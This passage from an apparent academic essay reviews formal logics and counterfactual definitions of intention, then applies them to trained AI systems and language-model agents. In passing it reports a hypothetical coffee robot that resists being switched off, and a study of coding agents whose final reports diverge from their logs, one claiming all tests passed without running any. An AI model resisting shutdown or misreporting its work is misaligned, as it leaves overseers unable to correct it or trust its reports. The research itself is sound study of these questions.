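The three men now get different formulas. All of them intentionally fill the cistern, but the first two differ only in what they know and the last two only in what they intend, as Anscombe suggested by repeatedly asking "Why?"

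Here the intention set contains the knowledge set, so anything true throughout the intention set is also true throughout the knowledge set, and agents intend only what they know they are doing. Cohen and Levesque had the inclusion the other way round, so their agents had to choose everything they believed.

It is less clear what an intention set represents, because it can include situations that would not satisfy the agent. The first man's set has to include *u*, in which he sends poison to a household he means no harm, though he would be horrified to learn of it. If we left *u* out, he would count as intentionally seeing to it that the house has clean water, when it doesn't.

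The modeller also has to decide which situations to include. If the pump clicks in both *u* and *v*, the model implies that all three men intentionally make it click. We can prevent this by adding a situation in which the pump is silent, and do the same for every other side effect. But then we need to know in advance which results are side effects, so the logic records the difference between a side effect and an aim without explaining it. The explanation has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from whether the man would have kept pumping without that result.

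### Failing and trying

If intentional action implies knowing action, and knowing action implies success, then someone who tries to do something and fails has not done it intentionally. Suppose the third man pumps steadily without realising that a blocked pipe is diverting all the water into a ditch. He isn't sending poison to the house, so he doesn't know that he is, and the two implications mean that he isn't doing so intentionally. This is correct, but he still bears some blame.

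Broersen deals with unsuccessful action by weakening the agent's attitude from knowledge to belief. The third man *believes* that his choice guarantees poisoned water at the house, and beliefs can be false. If acting intentionally implies only the corresponding belief, the following can be true of him, where B stands for belief:

```
I [a xstit] q   ∧   B [a xstit] q   ∧   ¬[a xstit] q
```

We should read I here as describing how he means his choice, since he doesn't intentionally poison the water. In *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, Broersen argues that we can't distinguish choosing, acting and failing without the agent's own point of view. The objective formula ¬[*a* xstit] *q* is true of both the man with the blocked pipe and a man who stayed at home.

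Requiring belief still excludes Davidson's copier, who doubts that he is making ten copies. To cover attempts, Broersen (2011) weakens the attitude further in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic*. He gives agents subjective probabilities about what others are choosing at the same time, and represents an attempt as a choice that maximises the chance of success. If pressing as hard as he can gives the copier his best chance of making ten copies, he is attempting to make them.

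This also connects the third man more closely with the household's deaths. Suppose he thinks they are 80 per cent likely to drink the water rather than move out. Pumping gives him an 80 per cent chance of poisoning them and walking away gives him none, so by pumping he attempts to poison them. This is much closer to what a court would want to know than whether his choice guaranteed the result.

But the second man may assign the same probabilities, and he too makes the choice that is most likely to poison them. He therefore counts as attempting murder unless we also require him to be aiming at their deaths. In another respect, the requirement to maximise seems too demanding. A poisoner who buys a weak poison to save money has not maximised his chance of success, but he has still made an attempt.

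These distinctions don't remove the problem of causal deviance. The thesis *Deviant Causal Chains in XSTIT Logic* finds that Broersen's type of logic can't model deviant causal chains within a single step. A single step contains only a choice and what follows from it, with no intermediate events that could depart from the agent's plan.

### The chairman and the environment

Under these logics, the second man sends poison to the house knowingly but not intentionally. Anscombe would agree, but many people would not. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested how people use the word "intentionally" by giving short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

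In one version, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. The other version is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care about that either. Each person read one version and said whether the chairman had harmed, or helped, the environment intentionally.

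Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he did *not* help it intentionally. Knobe found much the same pattern with 42 other people and a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill, not caring that this moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. In the harmful version, 77 per cent called the side effect intentional, compared with 30 per cent in the helpful one. People also thought the agents deserved a lot of blame for the harm and very little praise for the benefit.

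The chairman's knowledge and aims seem to be the same in both versions. He knows what the programme will do to the environment, and he starts it only for the money. Under Broersen's formulas, he would therefore bring about both the harm and the benefit knowingly but not intentionally. Any definition based only on what an agent knows and aims at would also treat the two cases alike, so it cannot match the answers that most people gave.

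In *Intentional action in folk psychology*, Knobe (2003) reports four further experiments and, after ruling out several alternative explanations, concludes that judgements of good and bad play some role in people's concept of intentional action. Waleszczynski, Obidzinski and Rejewska argue instead that the important factors are how the value of the side effect compares with that of the main effect, and how the one affects the other. Another possible explanation is that people say "intentionally" because they want to blame the chairman and the question gives them no other way to do it.

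All of these explanations make it harder to claim that the operator I captures the ordinary meaning of "intentionally", but they are much less of a problem for the distinction the operator draws. The chairman acts in order to make money, not to harm the environment, whichever word people use. Lawyers need this distinction too. The legal study *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* separates effects that an agent acts in order to bring about from those she expects, and may even want, but doesn't act in order to bring about. It treats as a separate question whether the law should count some of the latter as intended.

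A logician who wants to follow ordinary usage could add operators for obligation to the formulas instead of redefining intention. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, combines such operators with knowledge and stit to represent the states of mind that make an act criminal. If the chairman has a duty not to harm the environment, he knowingly violates it in the first version of the story and violates no corresponding duty in the second. "He did it intentionally" could then mean either that he aimed at the result or that he knowingly violated a duty by bringing it about. This reading would fit the majority answers in both versions, and it would make the second man an intentional poisoner without giving him the third man's purpose.

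## Can intention be identified from what an agent would have chosen?

In Broersen's logic, the third man aims at the poisoning because the modeller has put the right situations into his intention set. Working out his aim from what he values and what he would have done in other circumstances would be more informative. Suppose the household is going to die that evening whatever he does. If he would then have had no reason to pump, he was pumping in order to kill them. If he would have pumped anyway, their deaths were a side effect. Anscombe's filter excluded the result from what the poisoner intended, whereas this test includes it without any extra stipulation.

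### Deaths for free

Suppose each man counts the effort of pumping as a loss of 1. The hired man values his wage at 10 and counts the deaths as a loss of 2. The poisoner gets no wage and values the deaths at 10.

| | Value of pumping | Value of refusing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired man, as things are | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 0 | Pumps |
| Hired man, deaths guaranteed | 7 | −2 | Pumps |
| Hired man, wage guaranteed | 7 | 10 | Refuses |
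| Poisoner, as things are | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | Pumps |
| Poisoner, deaths guaranteed | 9 | 10 | Refuses |

The hired man would still pump if the deaths were guaranteed, because refusing would lose him his wage without saving anybody, so he doesn't intend the deaths. He does intend to earn his wage, since he would stay at home if he were going to be paid regardless. The poisoner intends the deaths, because he would stay at home if they were guaranteed. Neither man intends the clicking of the pump, since neither would stop if it were going to click anyway. Broersen's model needed an extra situation with a silent pump to get this result.

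The simple test fails when a man has two reasons for acting, each sufficient by itself. Suppose he values the wage and the deaths at 10 each, and pumping is worth 19 to him. If the deaths are guaranteed whether or not he pumps, refusing is worth 10 and pumping is still worth 19, so he pumps for the wage. Likewise, if the wage is guaranteed, he still pumps for the deaths. The test therefore implies that he intends neither, although he wants both and pumping gets him both.

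Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) solve this in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* by guaranteeing several outcomes at once. They represent the world by a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. In the pump example, one equation might be "the household dies if and only if the man pumps". To guarantee the deaths, we replace this equation with "the household dies" and leave the others unchanged. The agent assigns probabilities to different causal models and a utility to each complete outcome. Expected utility (EU) is the average of these utilities weighted by probability.

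```
An agent that does a intends to affect the variables O if there is
a set O′ containing O such that

(1)  EU(a)  ≤  EU(a′, with O′ fixed as a would have made it)
     for at least one alternative a′ in the reference set
(2)  no smaller set inside O′ satisfies (1)
```

For the man with two reasons, *O*′ contains the wage and the deaths. With both fixed, refusing is worth 20 and pumping 19, and fixing only one isn't enough to make him refuse, so he intends to affect both. Condition (2) excludes side effects. If we fix both for the original hired man, refusing is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and pumping 7. But fixing the wage alone is enough to make him refuse, so *O*′ doesn't include the deaths.

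The first man believes that the water is clean, so he expects pumping to leave the household unharmed. The definition holds that outcome fixed, which gives him no reason to stay at home. He therefore doesn't intend to affect whether its members live.

Davidson would not be satisfied with this definition, because someone with two sufficient reasons may act on only one of them. Suppose the hired man would be glad to see the household dead, and values this at *d*. With his wage guaranteed, refusing is worth 10 and pumping is worth 9 + *d*. So the definition counts him as intending the deaths if *d* is more than 1, which is also when he would have pumped for the deaths alone. But even if he would have done that, he might in fact have pumped only for the money. The definition depends on what he values, so it can't represent which of his reasons he acted on.

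Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intention. An agent's blameworthiness for an outcome depends on how much more likely he made it than an alternative would have, and is less if the alternative was burdensome. The hired man can therefore be to blame for deaths he didn't intend. Even the first man can be to blame, because we need not use his own probabilities to judge him. Their example is a doctor who sincerely believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. We should judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

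### Compared with what?

The reference set is the list of alternatives we compare the action with, and it can change the verdict about what the agent intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist values each school or clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. Programme A supports five schools and four clinics, for a net value of 8, while programme B supports two schools and five clinics, for a net value of 6. He chooses A, and it seems clear that he intends to help both schools and clinics.

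If the reference set includes B, however, he intends to affect only the schools. With five schools guaranteed, B would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, so the schools alone are enough to satisfy condition (1). With four clinics guaranteed, B would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. If the only alternative is doing nothing, neither guarantee is enough alone, so he intends to affect both.

In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he does it for the money and to impress her. Compared with a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, he does it only to impress her. So the agent's beliefs and desires don't settle what he intends until somebody chooses a comparison. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since "Why did you take this job?" can be a question about either alternative.

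Ties cause a worse problem. Clara likes the sea and the mountains equally and goes to the mountains. If the sea is in the reference set, it is already as good as the mountains before we guarantee anything. The empty set then satisfies condition (1) and no larger set can satisfy condition (2), so by this definition Clara doesn't intend to affect anything by going. We can avoid this result by leaving the sea out of the reference set, but the sea is the alternative she was considering.

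The same thing happens when an agent knowingly chooses a worse option. If a diner drinks a second glass of wine although she thinks it would be better to stop at one, the definition implies that she drinks it with no intention at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that the agent consider an intended *action* at least as good as every alternative, so on their account she doesn't even intend to drink it. Most people would say that she drank it intentionally, out of weakness of will.

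### From variables to outcomes

A surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore need a second definition for intending to bring about a particular outcome. The agent must intend to affect the variable (here, whether the patient lives), and the outcome must be the best of those the action might produce.

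In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue that this second definition counts the wrong outcomes as intended. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. It shows addictive videos to keep people watching. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns an even higher reward, though the algorithm can't make this happen. Because this is the best outcome, the second definition implies that the algorithm intends *only* the watching that happens while the user is asleep.

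Their own definition guarantees particular outcomes in particular *settings*. A setting fixes everything that the model leaves to chance, such as whether the user falls asleep. The definition applies both to single actions and to policies, which specify what the agent will do given what it observes.

```
An agent following policy π intentionally causes outcome o in
setting e if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes o, and a set
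of settings for each outcome in Y, with e among the settings for o,
such that

(1)  EU(π)  ≤  EU(π′, with each outcome in Y fixed as π would have
                   made it, but only in that outcome's settings)
     for at least one alternative policy π′
(2)  no smaller choice of outcomes or settings satisfies (1)
```

Suppose that on one day in five the household fetches its own bucket from the poisoned source and will die whether or not the poisoner pumps. He doesn't know which days these are. Pumping is worth 9 to him and refusing is worth 2, but refusing would be worth 10 if we guaranteed the deaths on the other days. Guaranteeing them on the bucket days too would add nothing, so condition (2) leaves those days out. He therefore intentionally causes the deaths only on days when they depend on his pumping.

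Settings also help with Bratman's video game example, in which a player aims at two targets and knows she can't hit both. If playing takes her little effort, she would stop only if we guaranteed her a hit on target 1 in the settings where her left hand would succeed and a hit on target 2 in the settings where her right hand would. She therefore intends to hit target 1 in some settings and target 2 in others. Bratman worried that intending both hits would be inconsistent, but here she doesn't intend both in any one setting.

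### Causes, means and side effects

Ward and colleagues prove from this definition that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, the outcome would not have happened without the decision, perhaps while we hold some other facts fixed. Holding facts fixed matters when there is a backup cause. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it had she not thrown, her throw still counts as the cause because we can hold fixed that Billy didn't throw.

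It follows that nobody intentionally causes what he believes he can't affect. But the definition only requires that he cause the outcome in his own model. If the third man is unknowingly pumping into a blocked pipe, he still causes the deaths in his model, so by the definition he "intentionally causes" the deaths of people who are still alive. It would be clearer to say that he acts with the intention of causing them. The definition also doesn't address deviance. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's climber had no alternative when he let go, but this is what an account of deviance would have to explain.

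A second pair of theorems concerns the causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects:

```
            /---> cistern full -----> wage -----\
pumps -----<                                     >---> utility
            \---> poisoned water ---> deaths ---/
```

An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its utility. Conversely, for any outcome on such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intend it. The clicking of the pump has no arrow to utility, so the graph alone is enough to show that it isn't intended. The deaths have an arrow to utility even for the hired man, because he minds them, so we also need the equations and probabilities to show that he doesn't intend them.

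These are also the conditions for an *instrumental control incentive*, which Tom Everitt and others had defined earlier. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive if being able to control a variable separately from everything else its decision affects would make a difference to its utility. But incentives concern what would be useful to control under the best policies, while intentions concern why the agent chose its actual policy.

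The link between intention and instrumental goals matters because these goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else, are a common worry in AI safety. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot fetching coffee gets beans, works the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off. If any one of these steps were guaranteed to happen without the robot's effort, the robot could skip it and do just as well, so it intends all of them.

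Asking what an agent would have chosen improves on Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, which couldn't distinguish a means, such as a parcel robot's calling the lift, from a side effect, such as its scuffing the floor. The robot could skip calling the lift if it were going to come anyway, but would still have to make the delivery even if the floor were going to be scuffed anyway.

### Trying it on trained systems

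We cannot directly observe the beliefs and utilities of a system that has learned its behaviour from data. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition, which relies on observation instead of comparing utilities. If the system behaves differently when we guarantee an outcome, it intended that outcome, provided again that no smaller set of outcomes or settings would have the same effect.

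The two versions provably agree under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it chooses a best policy after every possible change to its environment. It must also switch to the alternative policy when we fix an outcome, even if the two policies are then equally good.

Their first application reinterprets other researchers' experiments on CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on this version still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, which would have seemed equally interested in the coin in the standard game, had trained with coins in many different places. It stopped heading for the end when the coin was right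 in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, in a few conversations. They counted a change in the meaning of its answer as a change of policy.

| Task | What they changed | What GPT-4 did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already coming | Switched from "call for help, don't treat yourself" to recommending aspirin | It intended the user to get medical help |
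| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stopped hinting | It intended this |
| The same | The user says "apple" | Kept hinting at a yellow fruit | It didn't intend "apple" |
| The same, but the user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Moved on to "banana" | It intended "monkey" as a means |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | The user claims to know already how to make it | Switched from translating to refusing | It intended the user to learn how to make C-4 |

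The last verdict is hard to believe. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user mentioned C-4. Or it may have recognised this all along, but the explicit mention made it give more weight to being harmless. A useful control would be to mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, that would suggest the mention of C-4 changed its behaviour, rather than the user's supposed knowledge.

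The problem affects the other conversations too. Telling a model that an ambulance is coming guarantees an outcome, but it also gives the model new information, which may change its answer for some other reason. Each condition has only one exchange, so the conversations illustrate a method more than they measure GPT-4.

Robust optimality is also a strange assumption to make about agents with plans. A bold agent in the Tileworld finishes its current plan before reconsidering. If we guaranteed its goal halfway through, it would carry on, and the behavioural test would imply that it never had the goal. The test would also fail for a poisoner who doesn't notice that his victims are already dying. An agent may fail to adapt because it didn't want the outcome, but it may equally be stubborn, busy or badly informed.

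### How hard is it trying?

Courts usually need to assess an agent after something has gone wrong, and real agents are rarely optimal. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on safety and accountability, measures intention by degree. He models the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action in a state leads to each next state. The agent is a policy that assigns an action to every state. For a given state and outcome, he compares three probabilities:

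```
P_max     the highest probability of the outcome under any policy
          allowed in the comparison
P_min     the lowest such probability
P_agent   its probability under the agent's own policy

agency              =  P_max − P_min
intention quotient  =  (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)
```

Agency measures how much difference the agent could make. The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring about the outcome and 0 if it does as much as possible to avoid it. The quotient for several states together is the average of their individual quotients, with more weight given to states where the agent has more agency.

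A single state can be very misleading. If the household has an 80 per cent chance of drinking the water that the man pumps, and none otherwise, his agency is 0.8. All three men pump, so all three have a quotient of 1, including the one who has never heard of the poison. We have to look at what they would do in other states:

| State | Hired man | Poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Only the poisoned source, wage paid | 1 | 1 |
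| A clean source available too, wage paid | 0 | 1 |
| Only the poisoned source, no wage | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 1 |

The first man would also refuse to pump without a wage, but if he had two sources, he might use the nearer one. If that source was poisoned, he would average 0.67 and appear more intent on murder than the man who knows about the poison.

Cano Córdoba tests the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing, where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. He programmed the car to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. He had decided beforehand to require an average agency of at least 0.5, and then to treat a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. Along the actual sequence of events, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its average agency was only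 0.18, so the result was inconclusive.

The program then generated similar scenarios by changing the visibility, the slipperiness of the road and how cautiously the pedestrian crossed. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency 0.50, which was enough evidence of intention. He also compared three drivers:

| Driver | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Agency | Conclusion |
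|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

Cano Córdoba's results match how he designed the drivers, which is encouraging, but he hasn't tested whether they match people's judgements. The method also leaves out beliefs. He gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and so speeds only in slow areas. His measure counts this as evidence of intentional speeding. He replies that for other road users the fault is "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding. That may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but the car is still trying to obey the sign.

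He also defines commitment, by analogy with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals but with probabilities in place of the agent's beliefs about success. The definition uses a small threshold δ_B and a high threshold δ_I:

```
An agent is committed to an outcome along a run of events if, from
some step k onwards, its intention quotient is at least δ_I whenever

   P_max > δ_B        (the outcome is not yet nearly hopeless)   and
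   P_min < 1 − δ_B    (the outcome is not yet nearly certain)
```

This lets an agent give up on a nearly hopeless goal, or turn to something else once success is almost assured. But the definition is too easy to satisfy. If the run ends with the outcome, we can take *k* to be the last step, when the outcome is certain and the definition requires nothing of the agent. Every driver who hits the pedestrian, including the cautious one, would count as having been committed to doing so. The definition needs to require that *k* come early enough that the agent still has a choice.

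### Is the pattern enough?

An electric motor with a float switch pumps until the cistern is full. If somebody fills the cistern first, the motor stays off, so by the behavioural test it intends to fill the cistern. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. But a critic can object that even perfectly rational behaviour doesn't show that a system has a plan, because a machine could produce it by looking up the best action for every situation in an enormous table.

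The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential reply to objections of this kind. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up or from what its maker designed it to do. We can also adopt what he calls the *intentional stance*, where we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act rationally. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) claims that "all there is" to having beliefs is being reliably predictable in this way. His claim is about beliefs and desires, but it extends naturally to intentions.

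The intentional stance seems to attribute beliefs and desires to far too many things. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that the stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do, since we already knew it wouldn't move and we chose the beliefs to fit. With a chess computer, the stance may be the only practical way to predict the next move.

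Dennett holds that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it works is an objective matter. Whether something has beliefs therefore does not depend on how clever its observers are. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares. They would still be missing a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

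Dennett admits that a thermostat is a barely interesting case. Connected to different equipment, the same device could control the level of a tank or the speed of a train, so we have little reason to say that its states are about heat. If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would need a much more complicated interior and would be suited to hardly any other role. We can therefore infer something about what is inside a system from its behaviour, if that behaviour is rich enough. The float switch, like the simple thermostat, has too few ways of responding for "it intends to fill the cistern" to mean much.

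I think this is a good reply to someone who insists that the intention must be a particular object in the machine. It also suggests how to treat GPT-4 and the French instructions. If two interpretations predict its behaviour equally well, we should test them on more cases. If they still predict it equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

But the reply doesn't make the counterfactual test work as an account of *plans*. On the evening Clara decides on the mountains, she hasn't acted yet, so there is no action whose reasons we could test. Dennett could still point to a pattern. If her neighbour now asks her to look after the dog that week, she will say no, though before deciding she might have said yes. To predict this, we need to know what she has decided as well as what she believes and wants. A test for plans would have to look for such differences, and it couldn't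 assume robust optimality, because an agent that works out the best policy afresh after every change doesn't need to keep yesterday's decision.

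## Do agents built on language models intend and carry out plans?

An agent built on a language model often writes its plans down, so a decision it made yesterday should be easy to find. A language model continues a text one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model and a *harness*, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and tracks the state of the task.

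Suppose a language model now runs the parcel robot. Somebody asks for a delivery, the model writes "take the lift, go to Room 12, put the parcel down", and the harness copies this note into every later prompt.

Writing the note shows only that the robot can produce a recipe, like those in Rosie's plan library, which isn't enough for intention under any theory. The robot might also have an internal state that represents Room 12 and causes it to head there, which would partly satisfy a causal theory such as Davidson's. Or it might keep to the delivery when a corridor is crowded, turn down conflicting errands, and stop once the parcel has arrived. Bratman's theory requires this steadiness, and Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals require a stricter form of it. Any one of these could be true of an agent without the others.

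### The rabbit at the end of the line

The best evidence that language models have internal states that guide later output comes from rhyming verse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when they suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". Anthropic reports that the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

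*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a language model plans. The model's representation of a word must cause it to write that word later, and must also cause it to write earlier words that lead up to that word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", which may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" in between anyway, so it meets only the first condition. The second condition resembles means-end reasoning, because the end affects the choice of earlier steps.

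Researchers tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features that represent "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even in medium-sized models that had got the sentence wrong. In rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to reach it.

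A representation can also be present without affecting what the model writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break. The classifiers worked well on the largest models from three families. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the model switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because these models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

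This is like Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, since a model may represent a rhyme without that affecting what it writes. With a model, though, researchers can replace the internal state that represents the rhyme and see how the output changes.

The studies differ on how common this planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The studies may disagree partly because they look for planning in different places, since a model that keeps drawing on the first line could still choose its words to reach a rhyme.

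At most, the representation of "rabbit" is like an intention in action that lasts for one line. Hanna and Ameisen also note that their planning features seem simply to represent a word and are not specific to planning. So if the model intends to write "accountant", this must be because of how it uses the representation. That need not count against the model having an intention, since a belief that the parcel is in Room 12 and an intention to get it there also have the same content but different effects.

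### Plans that agents write and drop

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' written plans with logs of what the agents did, using sessions from real developers. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the agents did not carry out an average of 27.7 per cent of their stated steps.

The figure is rough. The study sorted planned steps and actions into six types, such as reading files and running commands. This hides some abandoned steps, because a plan to read one file could count as fulfilled if the agent read another. The language model that extracted the plans also invented about one step in five, so some steps counted as abandoned may never have been planned.

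An agent that drops a step may still have intended it. Rosie was right to give up replacing the picture tube when she saw the contrast knob. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued that plans are resources for action and don't control it. Consistent with this view, developers were no more likely to rewrite an agent's code when the agent had strayed from its plan. But the study doesn't record why agents dropped steps, so we can't tell whether they had learned something or lost track of the plan.

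On average, an agent's final report mentioned only about 9 per cent of the actions in the log. When an agent had followed its plan, its report gave events in the same order as the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. These reports were more like the list carried by Anscombe's shopper, which still has "butter" on it after he has bought margarine, than the detective's list, which is corrected to match the shopping. One agent reported that all tests had passed although it had never run any. Asking an agent what it was doing, and why, is therefore a poor way to find out what it intended.

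### Remembering to act

An agent that decides on Monday to do something on Friday has to act when Friday comes, without anybody telling it to. Psychologists call this *prospective memory*. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested it by putting eight language models through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its deferred tasks is due. Some cues appear in the story, but others only appear if the agent checks the clock, its email or another source. The score penalises both forgetting and acting at the wrong time:

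```
score  =  2 × correct actions
          ---------------------------------------------
          2 × correct actions + false alarms + misses
```

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got the highest score, 79.1 per cent, when it could choose to receive regular reminders to check for changes. The paper's abstract reports 65.1 per cent for this agent, but the paper's tables show that this was the average for all eight models. For each of four set-ups, the table gives averages and the total false alarms across the eight models.

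| Set-up | Score | False alarms | Tasks from an earlier day done | Changed tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| Keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| May choose to have reminders | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Gets a reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |

The to-do list reduced false alarms, but agents that kept one did slightly fewer of the tasks they had learned about on an earlier day. The week contains only seven such tasks, so the difference is 4 attempts out of 56 and may be due to chance. Still, writing an intention down didn't ensure that the agent acted on it. Agents did worst on tasks whose cue was somewhere other than the story or the clock, doing no more than 16.7 per cent of them in any set-up.

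*TriggerBench* (2026) separates remembering an intention from acting on it. Models that had to keep track of 100,000 tokens of text could still retrieve almost everything when asked, but they were much worse at acting unprompted at the right moment.

A person can intend to do something and still forget to do it, as in Bratman's example of the bookshop. But his intention to stop there shapes the rest of his day, for instance by making him bring enough money for a book. A task on an agent's to-do list has much less influence if it affects nothing until a reminder arrives.

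### Acting, and knowing when to stop

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents' plans work. It uses 50 tasks written in ordinary English, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and finding beds for hospital patients. Each task has a formal model, hidden from the agent, that determines when an action is possible and what it changes. Ten of the tasks have no solution.

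The study covers 1,800 attempts by four models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in versions from summer 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, released in early 2025. All four are old as of October 2026. The researchers chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they tested were designed for such models.

In the offline version, the model writes a complete plan before any action occurs. GPT-4o did best, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78 per cent) when prompted to think step by step. In the online version, an agent acts one step at a time and can inspect the situation at any time, but an impossible action ends the attempt. GPT-4o again did best, with 16 out of 40.

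Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the online version isn't inherently harder. An agent could use four queries to read the whole task, write the plan it would have written offline, and then carry it out, so it would do at least as well online as offline. The real agents mostly didn't work this way. They checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and impossible actions caused 84 per cent of their failures on solvable tasks.

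The paper's comparison of these agents to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents seems too generous. Bold agents did well in the Tileworld when little changed, and nothing changes in these tasks unless the agent changes it, so a bold agent with a good plan would have done well here. As the paper also suggests, these agents seem to commit to single actions before they have a complete plan, so they have too little of a plan to follow.

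On the ten impossible tasks, the systems declared the task impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent. They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues connect these results to Cohen and Levesque's rule that a rational agent drops a goal it believes to be impossible, and say that the systems almost never do so.

But that rule only applies to an agent that *believes* its goal is impossible. If an agent fails to notice that the only truck is missing, it lacks that belief, and the definition of a persistent goal requires it to carry on. The 8.9 per cent therefore measures how well these systems recognise impossibility, not whether they respond to it properly. To test whether an agent follows the rule, a researcher could tell it that there is no truck and no other way to deliver the package, check that it concludes the delivery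 is impossible, and see whether it stops.

Models trained to reason at length may do better. The paper cites earlier work in which o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, recognised 27 per cent of impossible block-stacking problems as impossible. That model also dates from 2024, so neither figure is a good guide to what the latest agents can do.

### "I'll remind you tomorrow"

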